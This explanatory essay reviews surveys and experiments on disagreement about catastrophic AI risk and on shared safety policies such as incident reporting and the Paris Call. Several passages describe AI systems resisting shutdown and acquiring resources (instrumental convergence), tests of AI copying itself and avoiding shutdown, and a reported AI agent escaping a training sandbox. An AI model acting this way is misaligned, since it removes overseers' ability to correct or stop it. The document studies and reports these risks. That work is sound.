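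## Whether knowledge or argument brings views together

AI experts who know the literature on AI safety tend to be slightly more worried about catastrophe than those who don't, so learning about the subject doesn't reliably make people less worried. Arguments can raise the concern of people who have heard little about AI risk, at least for an evening, but have done much less to bring the views of people who firmly disagree closer together. Hardly any of this evidence comes from executives.

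### What AI experts know about the case for worry

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field, a researcher on an AI safety fellowship, emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at a large machine-learning conference. The 111 who responded rated how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning, and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI.

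One of the safety ideas was instrumental convergence, the expectation that AI systems with very different goals will pursue some of the same intermediate goals. Whatever its goal, a system is more likely to succeed if nobody switches it off and it has plenty of money and computing power. A capable system might therefore resist being shut down even though nobody designed it to want to survive.

Field writes in the abstract that only 21% of the experts had heard of this idea. But in the detailed results, 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. At least 37% must therefore have heard of it, which is still low for an idea so central to the case for worry.

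Field reports that 78% of the experts nevertheless agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (the table of results has 77%). But 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so if everyone answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with both statements. Someone can think researchers should be concerned about a risk without thinking it is large.

For five of the statements, the table gives the share who agreed and each group's average on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research.

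| Statement | All who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
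| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

The group averages come from few people. Field's percentages for each occupation fit a total of 86 respondents, not 111, which would mean 57 academics, 14 people in industry and 8 safety researchers. The small differences between academics and industry could easily be due to chance.

Experts who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated (correlation −0.23). Field concludes that unfamiliarity goes strongly with low concern, but this correlation is weak and accounts for only about 5% of the variation in experts' answers. The link was clearer for scalable oversight, the study of methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Among experts who knew that idea well or fairly well, 15% thought we can always turn off a misbehaving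 AI, compared with 41% of the others.

Even a weak link between knowing the arguments and being more concerned counts against the prediction that familiarity calms people, if familiarity means knowing the arguments. Knowing how AI works may have a different effect, because the most concerned experts knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning than the rest. Field didn't ask the experts how much they used AI. Using it doesn't always reassure people, since many daily users want AI development to slow down.

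The experts' answers formed two clusters, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Experts who wanted AGI soon rated the statement about turning AIs off 3.4 on average, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted it. That statement was about whether anyone could stop a dangerous system, whereas Pew asked about people's control over AI in their own lives.

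### Whether the reading or the worry came first

People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about AI safety, so worry could lead to knowledge instead of the other way round. This is very likely true of the safety researchers, who may have chosen their work because they were worried and then learned its vocabulary on the job. Most of them came from Field's own fellowship, which also funded the survey. Seven or eight people who knew the literature well and were far more worried than everyone else could produce most of a correlation as weak as −0.23. Field doesn't report the correlation without them.

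In the larger AI Impacts survey, respondents who had thought most about smarter-than-human machines gave higher estimates. This doesn't establish that thinking about the subject raised their estimates, because worried people probably also spend more time thinking about it.

An experiment within Field's survey avoided this problem by randomly assigning each expert one of four short texts. Three were warnings, one each by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but no text had a statistically significant effect.

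That result slightly favors the view that worry comes first. Only 87 experts continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text, which is too few to detect a modest effect. A few minutes' reading also doesn't teach someone a literature. The two explanations are compatible, since worried people may look for arguments that then worry them more.

### A public talk at Harvard

On March 11, 2026, about 180 people attended a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, argued for about 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned Soares for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models may be better at interpreting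 human values because they learn from human data. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares polled the audience anonymously before and after the event and matched the answers of 89 people. The average estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but that was only one step up among the seven ranges respondents could choose from. Most people (61%) didn't change their answer.

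| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The less people had known about the subject, the more their estimates rose. Estimates fell among self-described experts, but that result comes from two people and could easily be chance.

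The event did not bring these groups together. Beforehand, familiarity had no significant relationship with people's estimates. Afterwards, more familiar people tended to give lower estimates (a correlation of −0.25), because the newcomers had raised theirs and the others mostly hadn't changed. In Field's survey, by contrast, people who knew the arguments tended to be more concerned. The results probably differ because few people attend a talk with that title unless the subject already interests or worries them. Such an audience can hide a link between knowledge and concern, just as a group of safety researchers can exaggerate one.

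The size of the effect is uncertain for other reasons. There was no comparison group that heard a different talk, and the speaker was one of the two people who ran the poll. People who answer the same question again right after a persuasive talk may feel they should give a higher number, even anonymously. Attendees reported their prior familiarity only after the event, when those who had just changed their minds might have decided they hadn't known much before. Kestin and Soares report no later poll, so the change may not have lasted.

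### Eight weeks of argument between opponents

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, ran a tournament whose participants had firmer views. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster (someone with a record of unusually accurate predictions) gave 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much. Critics suggested that the superforecasters hadn't properly understood the arguments.

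In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe a more intensive attempt in April and May 2023. They used adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to state each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds. The participants were 11 people skeptical of AI risk, including nine superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about it, who were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material, debated on an online forum and talked in pairs on video calls, most of which had a moderator.

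| Median forecast | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (first forecast) | 0.10% | 25% |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (final forecast) | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI has severe negative effects on humanity in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |
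| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

These figures can't be compared directly with the AI Impacts results, because "existential catastrophe" here meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. A future in which people survived in large numbers but AI held all the power would not count.

The gap between the medians shrank by about five points, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. Six of its members lowered their estimates and none raised them. But three of the six attributed the change to growing government and public attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, not to anything a skeptic had told them. Five skeptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, excluding one who corrected a typo.

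Misunderstanding can't explain much of the remaining disagreement, because in a survey at the end, each side described the other's best arguments much as the other side described them. The skeptics thought that many separate things would have to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that theories without real examples deserve little weight. The concerned participants thought that nobody knows how to make powerful AI follow human intentions and that competition makes developers careless. They also expected instrumental convergence, in which AIs with different final goals pursue similar intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources.

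The forecasts for the next thousand years suggest that the two sides disagreed more about how soon AI would do great harm than about whether it eventually would. The skeptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. Rosenberg and colleagues call these worldview differences, but they are not cultural worldviews in Kahan's sense because they concern how to reason from evidence rather than how society should be ordered.

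Participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would most change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would make the skeptics more worried, and its absence would reassure the concerned group. Yet Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant only from 22.7 points to 21.5.

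Part of the reason is arithmetic. If *U* is the catastrophe and *C* is the finding, a person's estimates are consistent only if

P(*U*) = P(*C*) × P(*U* if *C*) + P(not *C*) × P(*U* if not *C*).

A skeptic who puts the chance of the catastrophe at 0.1%, and would raise it to 1% after the finding, can't give the finding more than a 10% chance, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. The expected change is therefore small for anyone who starts with a very low estimate. The actual change could still be large if the unlikely finding came, so evidence could still bring the two sides together.

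In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters predicted that AI would first win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts predicted 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025. The experts' closer forecast is a reason to trust them more on the speed of progress, but the participants in 2023 didn't expect most advances in AI's abilities to change their minds much about the risk. The skeptics said demonstrations of dangerous behavior would shift their views.

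These 22 people are a small and unusual sample. Rosenberg and colleagues chose them because they disagreed strongly and could argue well, so they may be harder to persuade than most people. In adversarial collaborations on other subjects, too, people seem to rarely change their minds completely. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars who had taken part in one reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none, and 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as "complicated".

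### Experts who saw one another's ratings

In the Delphi study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, 272 experts could influence each other without meeting. They were first asked about 24 risks from AI in September 2025. In October and November, they saw charts of everyone's answers and the anonymous reasons behind them. All but 58 completed the three rounds.

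The published study doesn't compare the rounds, so there is no evidence that the experts' rankings converged. A comparison would also have been hard to interpret. The team pre-filled later rounds with each expert's previous answers, which made it easy to leave them unchanged. And if the experts who dropped out had unusual views, the remaining ratings could have moved closer together without anyone changing their mind.

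The experts' main concerns varied widely. Asked to choose three of the 24 risks, 26.8% of them chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most popular choice. Choosing at random would have given each risk 12.5%. The five risks that the experts rated most severe had average scores between 3.44 and 3.49 on a five-point scale, so their order means very little.

The panel agreed more about who would suffer. The team counted a rating as a consensus when at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and most were exactly on it. By that standard, the experts agreed on 81% of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". They disagreed most about how likely the worst outcomes were. In comments that the team circulated before the last round, some predicted that AI systems with goals of their own would do severe harm,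 while others denied that AI has goals at all. Field found a similar division between those who see AI as an agent and those who see it as a tool.

The Delphi team thinks that better evidence could settle disagreements about who is exposed to a risk, but not disagreements about who should be responsible for it, because these depend on values. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD about AI debates on the Lex Fridman podcast, distinguishes more finely between definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. Two people can agree on every fact about an AI system and still disagree about how much risk its maker may impose on others.

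The Delphi team suggests trying adversarial collaboration on the disagreements that their method couldn't resolve. The 2023 project gives little reason to expect that this would produce agreement, though it did help each side find out where they disagreed.

### Whether extinction stories distract from present harms

Some critics think warnings about extinction do harm even when they persuade people, because they draw attention away from the damage AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly divided participants into four groups. One group read five news headlines and opening passages about extinction, another read five about present harms such as bias, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The fourth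 read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers.

The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, ratings of AI's capability to cause those harms also rose by 0.18 points.

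The only hint of distraction came from the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The result fell just short of statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested, and it didn't recur in the larger third experiment, where the rating rose by a negligible 0.11 points.

According to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, people worry much more about present risks than about possible catastrophes. In the third experiment, participants rated catastrophes as less likely than present harms, and AI as less capable of causing catastrophes. But they expected a catastrophe, if it happened, to have roughly the same impact as present harms.

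These experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people forget about bias or lost jobs. They don't settle the whole argument, because warnings about extinction could still take up legislators' limited time and newspapers' limited space without changing how much any reader worries about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi also measured the effect of reading five headlines once, not of years of coverage.

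### When knowledge divides people

People with different values may draw different conclusions from the same facts. In a 2012 study of 1,540 American adults, Kahan and colleagues compared concern about climate change with scientific literacy and skill with numbers. The people who scored highest on both were the most divided, though they should have agreed most if ignorance caused the disagreement. Higher scores went with slightly more concern among egalitarian communitarians and less concern among hierarchical individualists. Kahan's explanation is that people who reason well are also good at finding reasons to believe what others in their group believe.

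That study measured knowledge without giving anyone more of it, so it can't prove that teaching people science would divide them. An earlier experiment by Kahan and colleagues came closer by giving some Americans, most of whom knew little about nanotechnology, a short, balanced account of its risks and benefits. People with different worldviews had similar opinions of the technology if they hadn't read the account, but divided along cultural lines if they had.

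Kahan and colleagues also found that how a message is framed can narrow such a divide. In an experiment published in 2015, 3,000 people in the United States and England judged whether a climate change study was sound. Some had first read an article about limits on carbon emissions, and others had read about geoengineering, the use of technology to counteract warming. The cultural groups disagreed less about the study after reading about geoengineering. A hierarchical individualist may find it easier to accept that a danger is real if the remedy is more engineering instead of more restrictions on industry.

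Nobody seems to have tested either finding directly on AI. Field did not measure cultural worldview, and Hoes and Gilardi varied the dangers people read about, not the remedies. The closest evidence is from the 2021 survey by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, where egalitarianism was associated with opposite opinions of autonomous weapons among the public and among computing students. That resembles the result of the nanotechnology experiment, but the students differed from the public in many ways besides what they knew.

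If the framing effect found in research on climate change carries over to AI, individualist executives might take a warning more seriously when it comes with a proposal for better security or testing tools than with a proposal to limit what companies may build. This is only a guess, and it would be a poor reason to hide the case for limits from them.

### What might change executives' minds

As far as we can tell from the published details, few executives took part in these studies. Field's industry respondents were engineers or researchers, and Rosenberg and colleagues recruited forecasters and experts. At the Harvard event, 45 of the 89 people worked outside academia, but Kestin and Soares didn't ask how senior they were. Of the 227 Delphi experts who seem to have named a type of employer, 39 worked for companies, including nine at companies that build the most advanced AI. Hoes and Gilardi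 recruited members of the public online.

Any prediction about executives therefore assumes that they respond as other people do. Chief executives who have heard little of the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe might become more worried after a good talk, as the Harvard newcomers did. They would probably start from a much lower estimate of the risk, though, and nobody knows whether the effect would last. Those who have already considered the arguments and rejected them are more like the skeptics of 2023. A test in which an AI system evaded shutdown would probably persuade them more than another explanation of why a system might do so.

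Such a test could change an executive's estimate of the danger without changing the company's incentives. An executive who resists a safety measure because of its cost would still have that reason to resist it.

Who delivers a warning may also matter. Both sides in the adversarial collaboration said that learning whether their own peers had changed their minds about AI risk would be highly informative. Business leaders might therefore find a warning more persuasive from another chief executive than from a researcher, although none of these experiments varied the speaker.

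People with different risk estimates can still want similar precautions. Several of the skeptics considered even their own low estimates worryingly high. One wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policy response as a 25% chance.

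## Safety measures that groups support for different reasons

Most executives, investors and members of the American public want more oversight of AI, although they disagree about how much good it will do. Many of them aren't very worried, and those who are have different dangers in mind. They agree less about who should pay for safety or be in charge of it.

### More oversight than social media had

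In January 2026, 78% of executives, 79% of investors and 59% of the public told Just Capital that AI should face more regulatory oversight than social media has. The sample included only about 100 executives, but the 19-point gap between them and the public is too large to be due to chance. It also doesn't fit the common view that business leaders are relaxed about AI risk.

In the same survey, 52% of executives were highly concerned about AI safety. If everyone answered both questions, at least 26% of executives, 29% of investors and 12% of the public wanted more oversight without being highly concerned.

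Just Capital suggests that executives and investors may prefer clear rules that apply equally to all competitors. A company that pays for careful testing can lose business to a competitor that skips it, unless a rule requires both to test. Many of these executives probably run companies that buy AI rather than build it, so stricter oversight of developers would give them safer products at little direct cost. Neither motive requires believing that AI is especially dangerous. But Just Capital didn't ask people for their reasons, so these explanations are guesses.

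Social media grew with little regulation, so someone who wants one new disclosure rule for AI and someone who wants a government licence for every AI model would both choose "more oversight". The public's lower figure may partly reflect the widespread distrust of regulators that Pew found, since people can think AI is dangerous and still doubt that officials would make it safer.

Opinion on federal regulation was less lopsided. Stanford HAI reports a 2025 survey by the Civic Health and Institutions Project in which 41% of Americans thought federal regulation of AI would not go far enough, 27% thought it would go too far and about a third weren't sure. Democrats (45% to 27%) and Republicans (40% to 28%) gave similar answers.

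### Agreeing on a budget

In April 2026, Just Capital asked the public, investors and executives what share of a company's AI investment, excluding infrastructure, should go to safety. Most of the public (59%) and most investors (56%) chose more than 5%, while most executives (54%) chose up to 5%. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because the survey would put someone who wanted 5% and someone who wanted 6% in different groups. Few respondents could have known what companies already spend or what another 1% would buy.

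Executives differed more from investors and the public over help for workers who lose their jobs to AI. Only 17% of executives thought companies should spend more than 5% of their AI investment on it, compared with 43% of investors and 58% of the public. The public wanted companies to spend about as much on displaced workers as on safety. Executives probably answered this way because an AI accident can cost their own company money, while unemployment mostly harms other people.

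Executives' answers about local communities fit that explanation. In January, 53% of executives agreed that companies should pay local taxes without special breaks, compared with 75% of investors and 78% of the public. In April, 73% of executives wanted data center operators to compensate communities for higher energy costs and environmental damage, about the same share as investors and the public. Most executives' companies would not have to pay this compensation, since few of them are likely to operate large data centers.

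### Slowing down, with different dangers in mind

Just Capital's *People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) reports a poll of 1,000 American adults on August 18, 2026. It found that 72% supported pausing or slowing AI development so that each model release could be evaluated more carefully, half of them strongly. Among daily users of AI, 78% supported this, including 49% who supported it strongly. People who used AI less often were less supportive, mainly because more of them were unsure.

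Just Capital also asked supporters which concern they most wanted developers to address during a pause. The right-hand column shows the answers as shares of all adults.

| Main concern to address | Supporters | All adults |
|---|---|---|
| Data privacy and security | 21% | 15% |
| AI safety, losing control or AI causing harm | 20% | 14% |
| Accuracy and reliability | 16% | 12% |
| Job losses | 10% | 7% |
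| Society relying too much on AI | 10% | 7% |
| No specific concern | 23% | 17% |

About one adult in seven supports a slowdown mainly because of the dangers that safety researchers emphasize. Supporters don't need to share a reason to begin a slowdown, but they would probably disagree about when to end it. For example, better data protection might satisfy people worried about privacy but not those worried about losing control of AI.

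The question also combined slowing development and pausing it, policies that some people distinguish sharply because it's possible to support the first and oppose the second. Its wording included one benefit, more careful evaluation, and no drawbacks. Just Capital asked about drawbacks separately, and 40% of adults said it would be a major problem if the United States lost technological or military dominance during a pause. Among daily users, 46% said the same of more competition from Chinese models. At least 24% of daily users must therefore have supported a slowdown while considering that competition a major problem, but Just Capital didn't ask them to choose between slowing down and avoiding it.

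People agreed much less about who should monitor AI safety. The most popular choice was a federal agency like the Food and Drug Administration (23%), followed by a coalition of technology leaders (18%), an international board of industry experts (13%) and an industry association overseen by Congress (11%). Another 20% weren't sure. Daily users were the group most strongly in favor of slowing the industry down, but they were also more likely to choose the coalition of technology leaders (29%), which would let the industry supervise itself.

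### What companies disclose

Executives can publish a safety policy without waiting for a law, but few large companies have done so. Between March and August 2026, Just Capital searched public materials from 1,002 of the largest American companies for nine kinds of disclosure about AI. Only 10% had published a policy or principles about preventing harm, deception or manipulation. Disclosures about human oversight of AI (14%), protecting personal data (23%) and oversight by the company's board (26%) were more common. According to Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety*, 498 companies, including 48 technology companies, disclosed nothing on any of the nine subjects.

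Just Capital's review used a lenient standard, counting any policy that mentioned preventing harm. But it measured only what companies publish, and a company may have safeguards it doesn't disclose. Managers in EY's survey reported having most of the responsible-AI measures on the survey's list. Either companies do much more than they disclose or managers exaggerate, and we can't tell which from the review.

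Executives who ask for oversight may be sincere, since they have a reason to want a rule that covers everyone. A company that publishes a promise can be sued for breaking it, a risk that a silent competitor avoids. Still, telling a pollster that AI needs more oversight requires no commitment, and the scarcity of published policies suggests that some of the support would weaken if it required sacrifices.

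### Agreeing on a rule without agreeing on why

In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, a 1995 article in the Harvard Law Review, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that people who disagree about fundamental values can often accept the same rule for different reasons, without settling which reason is best. One person may support an endangered species law out of a duty to nature, another because ecosystems depend on those species, and a third because a rare plant might yield a medicine. People also lose less when they lose an argument about a particular rule than when they are told that their deepest beliefs are wrong.

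Sunstein also described the opposite kind of agreement, which he called incompletely specified, where people accept a general principle but disagree about what it requires. For example, many people who believe in racial equality are divided over affirmative action. Such agreements let people state a common goal but leave the practical argument for later.

People could support a rule such as "Companies must report serious AI incidents to a named agency within three days" for different reasons. But the 78% of executives who endorsed the principle "AI should face more oversight" may have disagreed about almost everything it would involve.

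### Incident reporting

Incident reporting means telling an authority, and perhaps other companies, when an AI system causes serious harm or nearly does. The surveys of executives, researchers and the public included no direct question about it, so the table lists each group's likely reasons and objections, inferred from the group's answers to other questions and from its position.

| Group | Likely reason for support | Likely objection |
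|---|---|---|
| Executives whose companies use AI | Early warning of faults in products they have bought | Reports could expose secrets, invite lawsuits or damage the brand |
| Engineers | They can learn from other people's failures | Extra work, and blame for honest mistakes |
| Researchers worried about losing control | Near misses would show how close the danger is | Reporting might replace stronger limits, and a report after a catastrophe is too late |
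| Academics worried about present harms | Records of harms that companies now keep private | Dramatic accidents could crowd out slow harms such as biased decisions |
| Investors | Better information about risks to the companies they own | A single alarming report could cause a sell-off |
| The public | Some check on companies that many people distrust | Confidential reports would tell them nothing |

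Business leaders and researchers can want the same incident report without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped a training sandbox, a closed computer environment meant to contain it. An insurance executive might want to hear about such an escape because it reveals a security weakness at a supplier. A researcher worried about existential risk would want to hear about it because it is an early sign that developers can lose control of their systems.

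Their disagreement about the size of the risk might well reappear as a disagreement about how to define an incident. Executives have reason to prefer a rule limited to events that have already caused serious harm, because it would mean fewer reports and less embarrassment. Such a rule would omit an escape that hurt nobody, which is the kind of event worried researchers most want to know about.

Some of the objections are easier to deal with, and the possible compromises don't depend on anyone's estimate of the chance of extinction. Companies could send technical details to an agency in confidence, and the agency could warn other developers and publish yearly totals. This would protect secrets and give the public some information, though probably less than many people want. Legislators could also protect engineers who promptly report their own mistakes.

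### The Paris Call

On November 9, 2026, governments and companies with very different interests signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. It also lists ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI, and four civil-society signatories, including LawZero, the safety organization of AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits one company, Sakana AI, without explanation. The declaration was still open to new signatories, which probably explains the extra countries.

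*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the call, although the US Treasury secretary took part in the meeting. The lack of US and Chinese signatures is a serious weakness because several of the most important developers are American or Chinese. But people in other countries may not have trusted either government to lead. In a spring 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, reported by Stanford HAI, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China.

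The declaration fits Sunstein's account of how people can agree for different reasons. It describes AI as a source of economic and scientific progress and lists cyberattacks, dangerous weapons and loss of control among the risks. An executive hoping for wider adoption and a researcher afraid of extinction could each find a reason to sign.

Some of the promises are fairly specific, and outsiders could eventually check whether the promised measures exist. Developers committed to building mechanisms that can shut down models they control, including during training and internal use. Governments committed to offering whistleblowers confidential channels for raising concerns. The signatories also agreed to publish safety evaluation results in a standard format, except for sensitive findings.

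The promise about outside testing is much weaker. Developers will support evaluations by independent experts "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the text doesn't name anyone to decide when that is. The signatories also promised to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognize, but this requires nothing of developers where no such standards exist. Stanciuc notes that the declaration contains no shared risk limits, and reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks it lacks effective enforcement.

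The signatories did little more than approve of the idea of incident reporting. They "recognize the value" of strengthening existing arrangements and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". No developer promised to report a particular kind of incident to a particular authority by a deadline. Even the inclusion of "verification" is uncertain, since the word appears among the urgent priorities in the Dutch government's text but not in the same sentence in Canada's.

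The Paris Call is therefore mostly an incompletely specified agreement. Its signatories agreed on principles but postponed most of the decisions that would require anyone to pay, open their systems to inspection or stop a project.

### Two plans for slowing development

Three weeks after Paris, the leaders of two of the signatory companies published different plans for slowing AI development, even though both leaders regard losing control of AI as a serious danger.

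In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve AI's capabilities so that safety work can keep up. On November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the general pace of development. Amodei rejects stopping or pausing altogether as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He could still have counted as a supporter of "pausing or slowing" in Just Capital's poll.

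Hours later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, set out their own plan in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026). They want developers to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) may become relative to people. The limits could rise over time, but a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin points out that the plan doesn't specify the first limit, who would check that companies comply, or what would happen if they didn't.

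| | OpenAI's leaders | Anthropic's chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| What to limit | How far AI's abilities may exceed people's | How fast AI advances, especially by improving itself |
| Who should act | Developers, by agreeing on shared limits | Legislators, with companies taking voluntary steps first |
| Who should check | Not specified | Evaluators with access inside each company |
| What the company has done | Paused work on its most capable models in September | Delayed training its next model by at least six weeks |

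They also disagree about measurement. OpenAI favors perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. The logarithm of perplexity is called the loss, and a lower loss means better predictions. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and that its models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, the perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. A perplexity of 2.7 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.7 equally likely next pieces of text.

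On December 4, Jared Kaplan, a cofounder of Anthropic, raised two objections to a limit on pretraining based on loss. Each company measures loss on its own private code, so the scores aren't comparable, and the limit would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for good results. He gave the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, which have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capability. A limit based on loss alone would treat them as equal. This is a strong argument against using loss as the only measure, but it doesn't rule out using it alongside others.

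OpenAI and Anthropic both say they have already accepted competitive disadvantages. Altman and Brockman say OpenAI's September pause hurt its competitive position. In a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model, one of the most capable, to improve later ones, according to Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. Because the companies are so close, each also has a reason to want rules that bind its rivals, and OpenAI argues that cautious companies will otherwise fall behind. Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of seeking regulation for its own advantage.

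Some people outside the companies want to go much further. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the response of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, whereas Amodei appears to think that domestic measures could achieve most of the reduction in risk. Both think that AI is dangerous and that development should slow down, but they disagree about how much time safety research needs.

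### Whether the agreement would survive the details

A critic could reasonably object that this agreement is an illusion. People support "oversight" or "slowing down" because the words don't specify who would pay, who would inspect or what the penalties would be. Executives' support for local taxes was much lower than the other groups', no candidate for monitoring AI had the support of even a quarter of the public, and the Paris signatories left enforcement mostly open. If the conflict is over these details, showing that the groups agree on the general idea may even help companies that would rather sign declarations than change what they do.

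Conflicts over cost and enforcement are often easier to settle than conflicts over the probability of extinction. People can compromise on money, exempt small companies or try a rule for two years, but bargaining won't change how likely they think extinction is. A vague promise can also be useful if critics can hold a company to it, as they might with the Paris shutdown pledge.

This reply works better for cheap measures than for expensive ones. Suppose a measure would remove a fraction *f* of the risk of catastrophe, and someone estimates that risk at *p* and the resulting loss at *L*. On a simple calculation, the measure is worth having if it costs less than *f* × *p* × *L*. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration between skeptics and people concerned about AI, the skeptics' median final estimate of *p* was 0.12% and the concerned group's was 20%. If the two sides agreed about *f* and *L*,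 the concerned side should be willing to pay about 170 times as much.

Incident reporting is probably a small enough burden for both sides to accept, and it has other benefits for people who think the probability of an AI catastrophe is close to zero. A long halt to the development of more capable models could easily be too great a burden for the skeptics, even if the concerned side would accept it. People can't avoid arguing about how dangerous AI is when they consider measures like that.

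Pollsters could find out where the agreement ends by describing a measure fully. Just Capital could ask half of each group whether companies should report serious AI incidents, and ask the other half the same question with a yearly cost, a named agency and a fine included. If these details reduced executives' support much more than the public's, that would suggest executives' support depends more on leaving them out.
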